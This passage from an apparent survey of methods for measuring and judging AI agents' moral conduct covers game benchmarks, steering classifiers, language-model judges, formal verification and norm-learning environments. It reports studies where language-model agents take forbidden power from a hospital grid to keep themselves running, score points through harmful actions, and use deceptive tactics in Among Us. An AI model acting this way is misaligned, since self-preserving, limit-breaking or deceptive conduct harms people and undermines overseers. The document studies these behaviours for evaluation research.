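She commits violations in three scenes. Counting by type would give four, because the threat falls under two types. Her disutility is 2, for the theft and the threat. Her power is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Under the Jiminy Cricket scheme, her immorality is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The program records the positive label for the gift to the beggar separately and doesn't subtract it.

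Now suppose that random play in this game averages 2.5 violations, a disutility of 2 and a power of 1.6. Her scores are

violations: 100 × 3 / 2.5 = 120

disutility: 100 × 2 / 2 = 100

power: 100 × 2 / 1.6 = 125

In a game where random play averaged six violations, the same conduct would score 50. A score below 100 therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved acceptably.

The scores would be the same even if the letter warned the city of an epidemic and saved thousands of lives, because each label describes one scene and their sum leaves out the reason for the whole journey.

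### Steering agents with predicted labels

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested several agents, including one built on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests have supported the basic finding that agents trained only to win points often do so by harmful means. Mujtaba and colleagues found the same pattern on ten of the games and then tried to correct it without retraining the agents.

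They trained a separate classifier for each type of behaviour to predict, from the text of a scene and an action, whether the action deserves the label. While the agent plays, the program mixes its preferences with those of the classifier:

π(*a*) = (1 − α) *P*_agent(*a*) + α *P*_classifier(*a*)

For example, if the agent would stab a guard with probability 0.8 and the classifier assigns stabbing 0.1, α = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.45. The classifier has no effect on the agent's play at α = 0 and alone determines the probability at α = 1.

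| Agent | Points won (% of available) | Power | Violations | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 | 102 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |

Steering with α = 0.5 removed the extra violations but also most of the extra points, so the agent ended up close to random play on both measures. The older method, which penalises harmful actions during training, left violations only slightly higher than steering did and kept nearly all the points. By these totals, steering is worth using only if retraining is impossible, although Mujtaba and colleagues present it as the better method for ethical behaviour.

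Steering works better against a single type of behaviour. Each steered agent targeted one type, and the totals for power and violations in the table are averages over those agents. With α = 1, steering against killing lowered the killing score from 162 to 50, and steering against deception lowered the deception score from 142 to 65. Killing and physical harm tended to rise when deception and spying fell, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. If an agent replaces a murder with a lie, the total number of violations stays the same.

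A classifier that is accurate enough to steer an agent may still be too unreliable for judging the agent's behaviour. On average, the classifiers found about 90% of the actions that should have been flagged and labelled about 89% of all actions correctly. But killing is rare, with roughly 100 positive examples to 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with those average figures would correctly flag about 90 killings and wrongly flag more than 2,200 other actions, so about 96% of the actions it flagged would not be killings.

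### Counting one forbidden act

A designer can avoid most labelling errors by defining the wrongdoing as a specific action in the environment. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) does this in a simulation where four copies of the same language model try to survive for 13 turns. Each loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down at zero. They can draw power from a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The researchers tell the agents in the prompt that tapping the grid is forbidden because it harms people. The simulator counts every tap, so no one has to interpret the agents' behaviour.

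Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models at three resource levels. When power was scarce, all four agents could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. At the other two levels, they started with enough to survive without taking anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid at any level. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 19.7 times per run on average when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. The four agents have at most 52 turns between them, so they spent about 60% of their turns tapping the grid when power was scarce. The taps when power was plentiful are more informative, because the agents did not need the power to survive. The models almost never shared power at any level.

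Mohammadi and Yavari also added a message after each tap to say that the agent felt guilty, and another after cooperative acts to say that it felt satisfied. For Gemini 2.0 Flash under scarcity, the messages cut the rate of tapping from 69% to 15%. This is a fall of 54 percentage points, or 78% of the original rate, though they report it as a 54% reduction.

They report that the messages worked far better than putting the same moral instructions in the initial prompt. That was clearly true in one of six comparisons: under scarcity, Qwen averaged 6.9 taps with the messages and 20.8 with the prompt. Gemini under scarcity averaged 8.2 with the messages and 8.5 with the prompt, and when power was plentiful both models tapped less with the prompt alone.

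The count is exact, but it covers only the wrongdoing that the designers foresaw. If an agent tricked the others into leaving the battery to it, the count would record no wrongdoing. Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that having agents identify other kinds of unethical action would be an important advance.

### ABHBench

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels the options at each decision instead of looking for a single forbidden act. It uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose main characters are androids that must choose between obeying people, preventing harm and protecting themselves. A model receives screenshots, dialogue and its own notes on the story so far, and chooses what the android does. To give every model the same input, Li and colleagues recorded 680 branching paths from six chapters, with 10,703 screenshots.

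Three members of the team independently rated 63 options across 30 decisions. They gave each option +1, 0 or −1 for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, based on Asimov's three laws of robotics. The raters agreed closely before discussing their differences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For each law, the program averages the non-zero ratings of the options a model chose and rescales the result, so that 0 means always acting against the law and 1 means always acting in line with it.

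A fourth measure, autonomy, combines these three and is low for models that put themselves ahead of people. Stability measures whether a model makes the same choice when the options appear in a different order, and certainty measures how far its choices are from random. All 12 models scored above 0.92 for stability, but the order still affected choices in some scenes. OpenAI's o3-mini took a violent man's gun 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second.

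The last two columns below show how often a model shot another android to get information that could protect people, first in a short text version of the dilemma and then in the game.

| Model | Harmlessness | Obedience | Self-preservation | Shot in text version | Shot in game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 0.684 | 0.351 | 0.543 | 77.1% | 0% |
| o3 | 0.680 | 0.430 | 0.608 | 87.3% | 0% |
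| GPT-4.1 | 0.608 | 0.284 | 0.530 | 5.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.581 | 0.339 | 0.702 | 57.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.499 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.371 | 0.469 | 0.619 | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the 12 models shot significantly less often in the game than in the text version. The other three had almost never shot in the text version, so their rate could hardly fall. The result is a reason not to predict an agent's conduct from its answers to short written dilemmas, though these are not the newest models.

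Separate scores are useful when duties conflict, because a single total would hide how the models differ. In one chapter, a man orders the android to stay still while he threatens a child. GLM-4.5V always protected the child, which counts against obedience. GPT-4o mini protected her only 9.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 always protected her too, but it also took the man's gun and ended up causing his death, which lowered its harmlessness score.

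The ratings contain contestable moral decisions. Li and colleagues rate shooting the android +1 for harmlessness, because it yields information that helps protect people, and rate refusing −1. Ten of the 12 models never shot the android in the game, and each refusal counted against them. Anyone who thinks the androids in the story can be wronged would reverse those ratings. The raters' close agreement doesn't settle this, because all three applied a definition of harmlessness that covers only humans.

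### What a language-model judge reads

Li and colleagues could rate every option in advance because there were only 63. When agents write their own messages or programs, nobody can list everything they might do, so a judge has to label the record of their behaviour (the trajectory) afterwards. A common approach is to give a language model the trajectory and a rubric (a list of definitions or questions) and ask for labels. The builder has to decide how much of the trajectory the model reads.

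In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi (2026) tested the effect of this choice on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent follows a written procedure: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds the right amount or passes the case on, and replies. Mohammadi took correct runs and changed one step in each, for example by deleting the eligibility check. The resulting dataset has 300 faulty trajectories and 100 clean ones, all with exactly known labels.

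| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Majority of three verdicts from that model | 84% | 1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model has the best detection rate only because it flagged nearly everything. The model that read only the reply couldn't detect four of the six fault types, because they leave the reply unchanged. For example, a customer gets the same message whether or not the agent checked eligibility. The model flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When the same model checked every step, it caught all 200 of these faults.

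The wording of the task also affects the model's verdicts. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, the model flagged these faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than their clean versions. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts cost more and did not measurably improve the results.

The model was still unreliable on some questions when it read everything. Some faulty replies contained one of four invented promises. The model flagged one of these promises every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

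### How well judges agree with people

Customer-support faults have correct labels by construction, but for most moral labels, researchers can only compare the judge's labels with people's. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for deception in a three-dimensional version of the game *Among Us*. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters who try to kill the rest without being caught. The other six carry out tasks and hold meetings to vote out suspects.

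Two members of the team annotated 48 game logs and drew up a rubric of 23 deceptive tactics, such as pretending to do a task, stalking a victim and inventing an alibi. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the rubric to label more games. For many of an imposter's physical actions, the log includes a private note in which the agent states its purpose. These notes help to distinguish pretending to do a task from doing it, but they could mislead the model if the stated purpose is false. Researchers can then count the labels by tactic or join them into sequences, such as a killing followed by a false alibi.

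Ahn and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. The two people reached 0.79 with each other, and the introduction to the paper gives 0.71 for the model and people. If chance agreement were 52%, for example, these values would correspond to agreeing on 90% and 86% of labels. But the section on evaluation gives the 0.71 as Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings, for which the two people reached 0.80. The model comes somewhat below human agreement on either reading, though the size of the gap is less certain than the introduction suggests.

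These labels identify tactics without implying that they are wrong. Everyone who plays *Among Us* accepts that imposters will lie, so an invented alibi in the game is deceptive but arguably not wrong.

Agreement was much lower in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), where a judge assessed agents' reasoning. The agents played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless character and had it write down its beliefs, desires and intentions. Three engineers and GPT-4o then assessed 162 samples by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the reasoning fitted the agent's action and whether it fitted the assigned character.

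The correlation between GPT-4o and the engineers averaged 0.28. It was highest, at 0.52, for whether a proposer's offer matched its reasoning, and close to zero, at 0.03, for whether a responder's reasoning matched its character. Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-4o often based its assessment on the final decision and overlooked incoherent reasons. If a selfless agent wrote that it wanted as much money as possible and then accepted a dollar, a judge with this bias would approve the reasoning because the acceptance looks selfless, even though the reasons don't support it.

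The low correlation may be partly due to disagreement among the three engineers, since no judge can agree closely with all of them when they disagree with one another. They agreed well on whether actions fitted the reasoning, with scores of 0.77 and 0.75 on a scale similar to kappa, but only weakly on whether reasoning fitted character, with scores of 0.26 and 0.38. Still, a bias towards outcomes is a serious fault in a judge of intentions, because an agent can do the right thing for a bad reason.

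### What happened and whether it was wrong

The available results only partly support the idea that language models are better at establishing what an agent did than at deciding whether the action was wrong.

| Question | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent make a procedural mistake that left the reply unchanged? | Exact labels | 200 of 200 caught, no false alarms in 100 clean runs |
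| Did the reply contain an invented promise? | Exact labels | 9 of 50 caught |
| Which deceptive tactic did the agent use? | Human annotators | Agreement of 0.71 |
| Did a responder's reasoning fit its assigned character? | Three engineers | Correlation of 0.03 |
| Is this act immoral by common-sense standards? | Labels from a hard test set | 63.4% correct, with a small model from 2021 |

The results can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models and tasks, and the statistics are not on the same scale. None of these experiments asked the same judge both questions about the same trajectories. The judges did best on mistakes visible in a list of recorded actions and worst on an agent's reasons. The invented promises are an exception, because the judge missed most of them even though whether a reply contains an unsupported promise is a question of fact.

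In a direct comparison of human annotators and language models, labels for whether a messenger took a purse could be checked against the simulator's memory. "Accuracy" in judging whether she was wrong to take it could only mean agreement with the people who supplied the labels, and that agreement may not show that a verdict is correct.

### When to read the simulator's state

If a wrong changes a known variable, the program should read that variable. Deaths, ownership, account balances and taps of a forbidden grid can all be checked this way. A language model would add cost and possible errors, and it might accept an agent's own description of events. Mohammadi's fixed rules caught every fault of the four types they covered and never flagged a clean run.

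Fixed rules become less useful when an agent can do a job properly in several ways. Mohammadi's original rules missed cases where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. Another rule, which required an exact sequence of steps, caught all 50 cases but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. For such jobs, a language model that reads the steps may be a better judge, provided someone has tested it on clean runs.

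A language model is also necessary when the wrongdoing depends on what an agent's words mean. No variable in a typical game records whether a message was a threat, an insult or a promise. The fixed rules didn't take the replies as input, so they flagged none of the invented promises.

Many cases need both a language model and a program. Suppose an imposter tells a meeting, "I was in the storeroom when she died." A language model can extract the claim, and a program can compare it with the imposter's recorded position. If the claim is false, the program can check whether the imposter had seen which room it was in, which helps to separate a lie from a mistake. The language model then handles only the step that requires understanding language, and a person who doubts the label can check each step separately.

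## Checking whether the verdicts are right

Someone who doubts a program's moral verdict may suspect that the program misapplied its principle, that most people would disagree, or that the principle is wrong. Each doubt calls for different evidence, because a program can apply a cruel rule correctly, and one trained in a slave-owning society could match the views of nearly everyone there and still be wrong.

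| Question | Method | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program apply its principle correctly? | Formal verification, or an environment with a known norm | Whether the principle and the description of the world are any good |
| Do its verdicts match human judgement? | Comparison with ethicists or annotators, on reasons as well as labels | Whether those people are right |
| Is the principle right? | Moral argument, helped by cases whose answer few people dispute | Whether the principle fails in some case nobody has considered |

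A principle loses support when it leads to an appalling verdict, but no number of acceptable verdicts can prove it right. None of the methods below can prove a principle right either.

### Proving that a program follows its rules

A model checker explores every possible run of a program, rather than only some cases as an ordinary test does, and reports any run that breaks a stated property. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies a model checker to a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each action available to a robot and keeps those whose results are least bad for people. In the paper's scenario, two people may walk into a hole, and the robot can divert them by getting in their way.

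In earlier experiments, small wheeled robots played both the rescuer and the people in danger. With one person, the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Those figures describe only the runs that took place. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

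They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person. They did prove a narrower property for each person:

□((danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen)

The symbol □ means "always". Whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never later believes that they have fallen in.

This version follows the paper's explanation in words. The brackets in the printed formula attach the first "always" only to the danger and the path. Read strictly, the formula covers only runs in which the person is in danger and reachable at every moment, so proving it would give a much weaker guarantee.

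Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected the property to hold for both people, since the robot might have to choose between them. It held because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, where the hole blocked it from reaching the second person whenever both were in danger. The second person can therefore fall without violating the property. The result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

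Other proofs concern choices where every option is bad. Dennis and Fisher describe a program that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's three laws. The model checker tried every combination of rankings for two or three tasks. Three tasks make three pairs, and under each law either task in a pair can rank higher, or neither, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. In every combination, the program picked a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports a similar proof for ETHAN, an agent that may violate a principle only when every other plan is worse.

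These proofs are easiest when an agent decides by explicit rules, which is why *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving an autonomous system's executive decisions to symbolic components. The checker can then examine the same code that the agent will run, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, and because it does this in advance, it doesn't slow the agent down. The checking itself can still be slow. Nallur cites a project on an uncrewed aircraft in which verifying four properties took four days.

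Dennis and Fisher stress that their proof about Asimov's laws did not show that anyone should want a robot to follow those laws. They therefore propose checking a second kind of property, which states the correct action in a particular scenario. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home which had refused to turn on its lights would always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. This property does not refer to any ethical theory, so checking it can reveal a theory that leaves people in a burning house even when the program applies it perfectly.

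### Checking rules that hold by degrees

Some moral rules use words such as "severe" that have no sharp boundary. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write such rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In their example, a patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot must choose whether to accept her decision, try again later or try again now. Under one rule, the risk is high if her condition is severe and her mental state is bad. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which measures the experts' confidence in it.

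Dyoub and Lisi turn their twelve rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a network with a node for each statement and a link for each rule. A program follows every path through the network. A path that stops too early indicates a missing rule, and a loop indicates circular reasoning. The program also looks for contradictory and redundant rules. They found no missing, circular or redundant rules.

A later comparison with a reference model, of the kind that medical experts would supply, showed that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The check on the network could not have found this omission, because the rules were internally complete.

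Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and calculated two results. The method takes the lowest degree of truth among a rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor. For a patient whose condition is severe to degree 0.9 and whose mental state is bad to degree 0.8, the degree of high risk is

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

In one case, the result exceeded the 0.7 that the reference required, so the rules passed. In the other, the reference required "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the robot's rules contained an error.

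A mismatch with experts shows that something is wrong, but someone still has to find out which side is mistaken, because the error may be in the reference. In this case, reaching "try again later" takes two rules, and the reference also gives each a certainty factor of 0.8. Even if every condition were completely true, the result would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no patient could meet the requirement. Dyoub and Lisi left out the second factor; with it, their patient scores 0.512.

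### Comparing verdicts with ethicists' choices

Dyoub and Lisi also describe an "ethical Turing test", which Anderson and colleagues proposed for a robot that cares for elderly people. The machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its choices match the ethicist's.

A program's score depends on which dilemmas the testers choose. Suppose an ethicist would respect a patient's refusal in 85 cases out of 100. A program that always respects refusals would score 85% without considering the patient. It would fail in the other 15 cases, including important ones such as a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because she doesn't understand what will happen without it.

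The test cases also need to be ones the program was not trained on. According to Nallur, an earlier system by Anderson and colleagues learned general rules from training cases, and these rules were meant to be acceptable to biomedical ethicists. If the test reuses the training cases, a match with the ethicists' answers shows only that the program can reproduce what it was trained on. Ethicists also disagree with one another, so a test against a single ethicist's answers measures only agreement with that person. Having several ethicists answer independently would at least show which cases they disagree on.

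### Changing one feature at a time

A match on a hand-picked case doesn't show which feature of the case the program responded to. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with templates based on causal graphs. The templates vary whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, each with eight versions.

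One hundred people rated ten of the scenarios, all involving mild harms because severe harm can overshadow the other features. People found an act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had the larger effect on permissibility, with an estimated difference of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for whether the harm was a means. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now outdated, followed the same pattern.

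Fränken and colleagues expected people to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but report no clear effect. However, their interval for permissibility, 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero and suggests that people judged harmful acts slightly more permissible than harmful omissions.

The wording of the scenarios may explain some of this. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park "as a means to" improve its facilities, which temporarily deprives residents of the park and disappoints them. The template labels this harm a means. But the residents' disappointment doesn't help improve the park, so it would be a side effect under the deletion test that Lindner and colleagues use. In the omission version, Noor fails to stop a colleague's renovation, so this version adds a second person as well as changing the act to an omission.

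GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote the scenarios, so Fränken and colleagues generated the two kinds of scenario separately, with human supervision. Anyone who uses generated dilemmas to test a judge should first check that the dilemmas in each pair differ only in the intended feature.

### Same verdict, different reasons

A judge may give the expected verdict for the wrong reason. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people and several language models each answered the same 500 short moral questions from an existing benchmark. For three of the five types of question, they also chose reasons from a fixed list.

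Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the people on 88% to 89% of the questions, but their reasons differed more from the people's. One question asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

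If the driver had instead said "No because I bought this car yesterday", the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a judge that had objected only to the theft would have no reason to reject it.

The same pattern appeared across the questions about duties and excuses. People most often judged the excuse irrelevant (38%), whereas the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The principle people most often named behind a moral assessment was keeping promises, which the models chose much less often.

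The next table gives the average agreement on reasons. Where annotators could choose several principles, agreement is the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one of them chose.

| Reason | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
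| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasise the gap between people and models, but the people in their study also disagreed with one another about reasons. A model's answers about the principles behind duties overlapped with a person's almost as much as another person's did. The models agreed with one another much more than people did, so asking three models instead of one may add little independent evidence.

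The study has only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background. It also measures the reasons that models state, which may not have produced their answers. A tester can check whether a stated reason has any influence by changing the fact it mentions and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Environments with a known norm

Human labels are an uncertain standard, but a simulated world can include a rule that determines the correct verdict in every case. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds 50 such rules into grid worlds such as a café and a clothes shop. The rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a language model can't rely on having read about them in training. One might require customers to queue in a zigzag, and another might reserve certain seats for people with a particular shirt colour.

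A newcomer spends 200 steps in the community without being told the rule. Anyone who breaks it can still complete the move, but a red cross marks them for one step. After the 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, its rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule.

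The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but revised its conclusion only after it was penalised itself. A judge that learns norms by watching would have the same weakness, and no violations of its own to learn from.

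NormGym tests agents, but its simulator also determines whether each move is permissible. A builder could therefore show a judge the recorded moves and score its verdicts exactly, once with the rule stated and once without. The first score would measure how well the judge applies a norm, and the difference between the two how much accuracy it loses when it has to infer the norm. The rules are fixed and the penalties immediate, so both scores may be higher than they would be in a community where people disapprove quietly or inconsistently. Neither score measures whether the norm deserves to be followed, since a judge could score 100% on a rule that denies seats to people in red shirts.

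### Searching for revealing cases

A large simulation has too many possible scenarios to test them all, and random sampling may miss the few that expose a fault. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical search to choose the next scenario. One model predicts measurable results, such as cost or fire damage, from the design of the scenario. A second predicts which results a stakeholder would prefer. The search favours scenarios that rank highly on the stakeholder's criterion and scenarios where the predictions are uncertain, because testing the uncertain ones provides the most information.

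In one experiment, a drone looks for fires and decides whether to spray a chemical retardant. Thirty numbers define each scenario, but only nine affect the result. GPT-4o stood in for the stakeholder and compared pairs of results, with instructions to favour high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, so the search was directed towards bad outcomes. It found higher-scoring scenarios than random sampling and the other methods tested, and Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test cases across their experiments.

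Parashar and colleagues assume that the tester knows every possible type of scenario and every relevant measurement in advance, and that the stakeholder's criterion stays the same. A fully specified environment makes the first assumption easier to satisfy, but someone still has to choose the measurements. If nobody measures harm to wildlife, nothing directs the search towards it. They also take no position on whether the criteria are correct, and using GPT-4o as a stand-in for the stakeholder adds the risk that it misinterprets those criteria.

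A builder could use the same kind of search to test a judge by rewarding scenarios in which two principles, or two descriptions of the same story, lead to different verdicts. This would find contested cases without anyone first deciding which verdict is right.

### From what people say to what is right

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements to label everyday situations. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat and colleagues, 2021) objects that such a model can only approximate the judgements of the population it was trained on. If 70% of annotators disapprove of an act and the program prints "it's wrong", it presents a fact about the annotators as a moral conclusion, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume questioned.

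Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging individual judgements leads to contradictions. For example, in an invented case, three annotators consider whether Ana wronged Ben by not helping him move house.

| | Did she promise to help? | Would breaking such a promise be wrong? | Did she wrong him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
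| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, but most annotators say the agent made a promise, most say breaking it would be wrong, and most say she did nothing wrong. A program trained on the majority labels would learn all three answers, even though no annotator gave all three.

Defenders of descriptive models can reply that these models are meant to predict what people would say, as a survey does, and not to determine what is right. Such predictions are useful for finding out which acts a community would find offensive. Defenders can add that hand-written principles also come from people, usually far fewer of them.

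This is a good defence of a program that reports "70% of these annotators would call this wrong", but a weaker defence of one that issues verdicts or controls what an agent may do. Talat and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues' aim of testing whether models can "make moral decisions", which goes beyond describing annotators' views. A builder who uses the majority's view as the standard has adopted the moral principle that the majority of these annotators should decide, and has to defend that principle like any other.

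### Famous dilemmas as tests

Many builders have tested their programs on a few well-known dilemmas, especially the trolley problem. Nallur calls these dilemmas "whetstones" and reports that researchers often consider a program successful if it resolves one in a particular way. He lists three others: whether a robot should risk itself to save an object from a burning room, whether it should bake a cake or kill someone when it is unsure which is right, and whether a care robot may lie to get a patient to exercise.

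Nallur acknowledges that these cases cover few domains and may reflect the biases of the technologists who choose them. Adding dilemmas would help cover more domains. He finds it harder to answer the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test, but expects engineers to keep using them because they need benchmarks and nobody has proposed an objective alternative.

Dilemmas such as the trolley problem are useful for finding out how principles differ, since several principles give different verdicts on pulling the lever and pushing the man. They are poor evidence that a judge is right, because people disagree about the answers. A current language model was also probably trained on many discussions of the trolley problem, so its answer may show little about how it would judge an unfamiliar case.

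Ordinary cases with undisputed answers make better tests of correctness. For example, the house should evacuate people during a fire, and a robot with nothing else to do should not knock anyone into a river. A program can fail such cases for trivial reasons. Nallur notes that a small typing error in the code that assigns values to outcomes could reverse a robot's priorities.

### A checking procedure

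A builder can combine these methods in four steps.

1. **Paired cases.** Write pairs of cases that differ in one feature, and record beforehand whether the verdict should change. Include changes that should make no difference, such as a person's name or the order of the options.
2. **Re-encoded cases.** Have at least two people describe the same story independently in the program's notation, then run the judge on every description that reviewers accept as accurate.
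3. **Disagreement reports.** List the verdicts and reasons for each principle, description and group of annotators. Give the number on each side instead of an average.
4. **A rule for withholding a verdict.** Decide before testing how much disagreement is too much. A strict rule returns a verdict under a principle only if every accepted description leads to it, and gives an overall verdict only if the chosen principles also agree.

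In the footbridge case, the utilitarian verdict and the do-no-harm verdict each stay the same across the four encodings compared earlier, so the judge can report both and name the principle behind each. The double-effect verdict changes with the encoding, so the judge should withhold it until someone has settled which encoding is accurate. The judge should also withhold an overall verdict, because the utilitarian and do-no-harm verdicts conflict.

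Withholding verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. If it answers 60 cases out of 100 and gets 57 right, its accuracy is 95% on the cases it answered, but it has correctly judged only 57% of all the cases. The builder should publish both figures. When an agent is waiting for permission to act, someone also has to decide what happens if no verdict comes. Stopping is usually safer for a delivery robot at the edge of a bridge, but not for an agent responding to a house fire.

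## Applying the method to real situations

Most of the judges described so far depend on a designer who knows every state, action and effect, and real situations have no such designer. One way to test how much this matters is to take a case that a program can already judge and remove its guarantees one at a time.

### A case the program can solve

Irene, an invented resident of a simulated care home, has refused her evening tablet. Her care robot can accept the refusal, remind her again or notify the nurse. If it accepts, she misses the dose. A reminder or a visit from the nurse gets her to take it, but she finds reminders annoying and the nurse's visits humiliating.

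| Robot's action | Tablet | Irene's feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Missed: −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Remind | Taken: 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Notify | Taken: 3 | −2 | 1 |

Under the utilitarian test, the robot should remind her. If it notified the nurse instead, the verdict is "impermissible".

### An open list of actions

A human carer might also ask Irene why she refused. Suppose the tablet makes her feel sick on an empty stomach, but she would happily take it with toast. Asking then has a total of 3, so the reminder the judge approved is no longer good enough.

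The comparison with alternatives fails in real situations, and the utilitarian test, the Asimov test and the blameworthiness formula all need it. The deontological test doesn't, because it depends only on the value of the act. The do-no-harm test also still works, because it only involves leaving out parts of what the agent did.

One remedy is to let a program generate the options. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory did this with their consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions before the robot chooses one. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the engine typically tries 30 possible next actions and simulates 10 seconds ahead for each. An early version divided the robot's surroundings into separate positions and tried every move.

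This works for movement because a robot that turns one degree further left ends up in nearly the same place, so a few moves can represent all of them. A few remarks can't represent everything a robot could say in a conversation. A program could try a thousand variations on reminding Irene and calling the nurse without ever including the option of asking her why.

A later version of the engine tested a smaller set of options supplied by the robot's control system. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the control system was already implicitly using ethical considerations when it produced those options. In 2018, researchers in Bristol were trying to let the ethical component request more options when none was good enough.

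Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, defend short lists of candidate actions. They cite evidence that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time, and they expect a short list to keep a robot responsive. These are good reasons for a robot to consider few actions, but they don't help a judge decide which actions the robot should have considered.

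A judge with an open list of alternatives, like one that searches only a sample of them, can show that an act fails the utilitarian test but cannot show that it passes.

### Uncertain effects

Now suppose that the robot is back to three actions, but a reminder works only with probability *q*. If it fails, Irene misses the dose and is annoyed as well. The expected value of reminding her is

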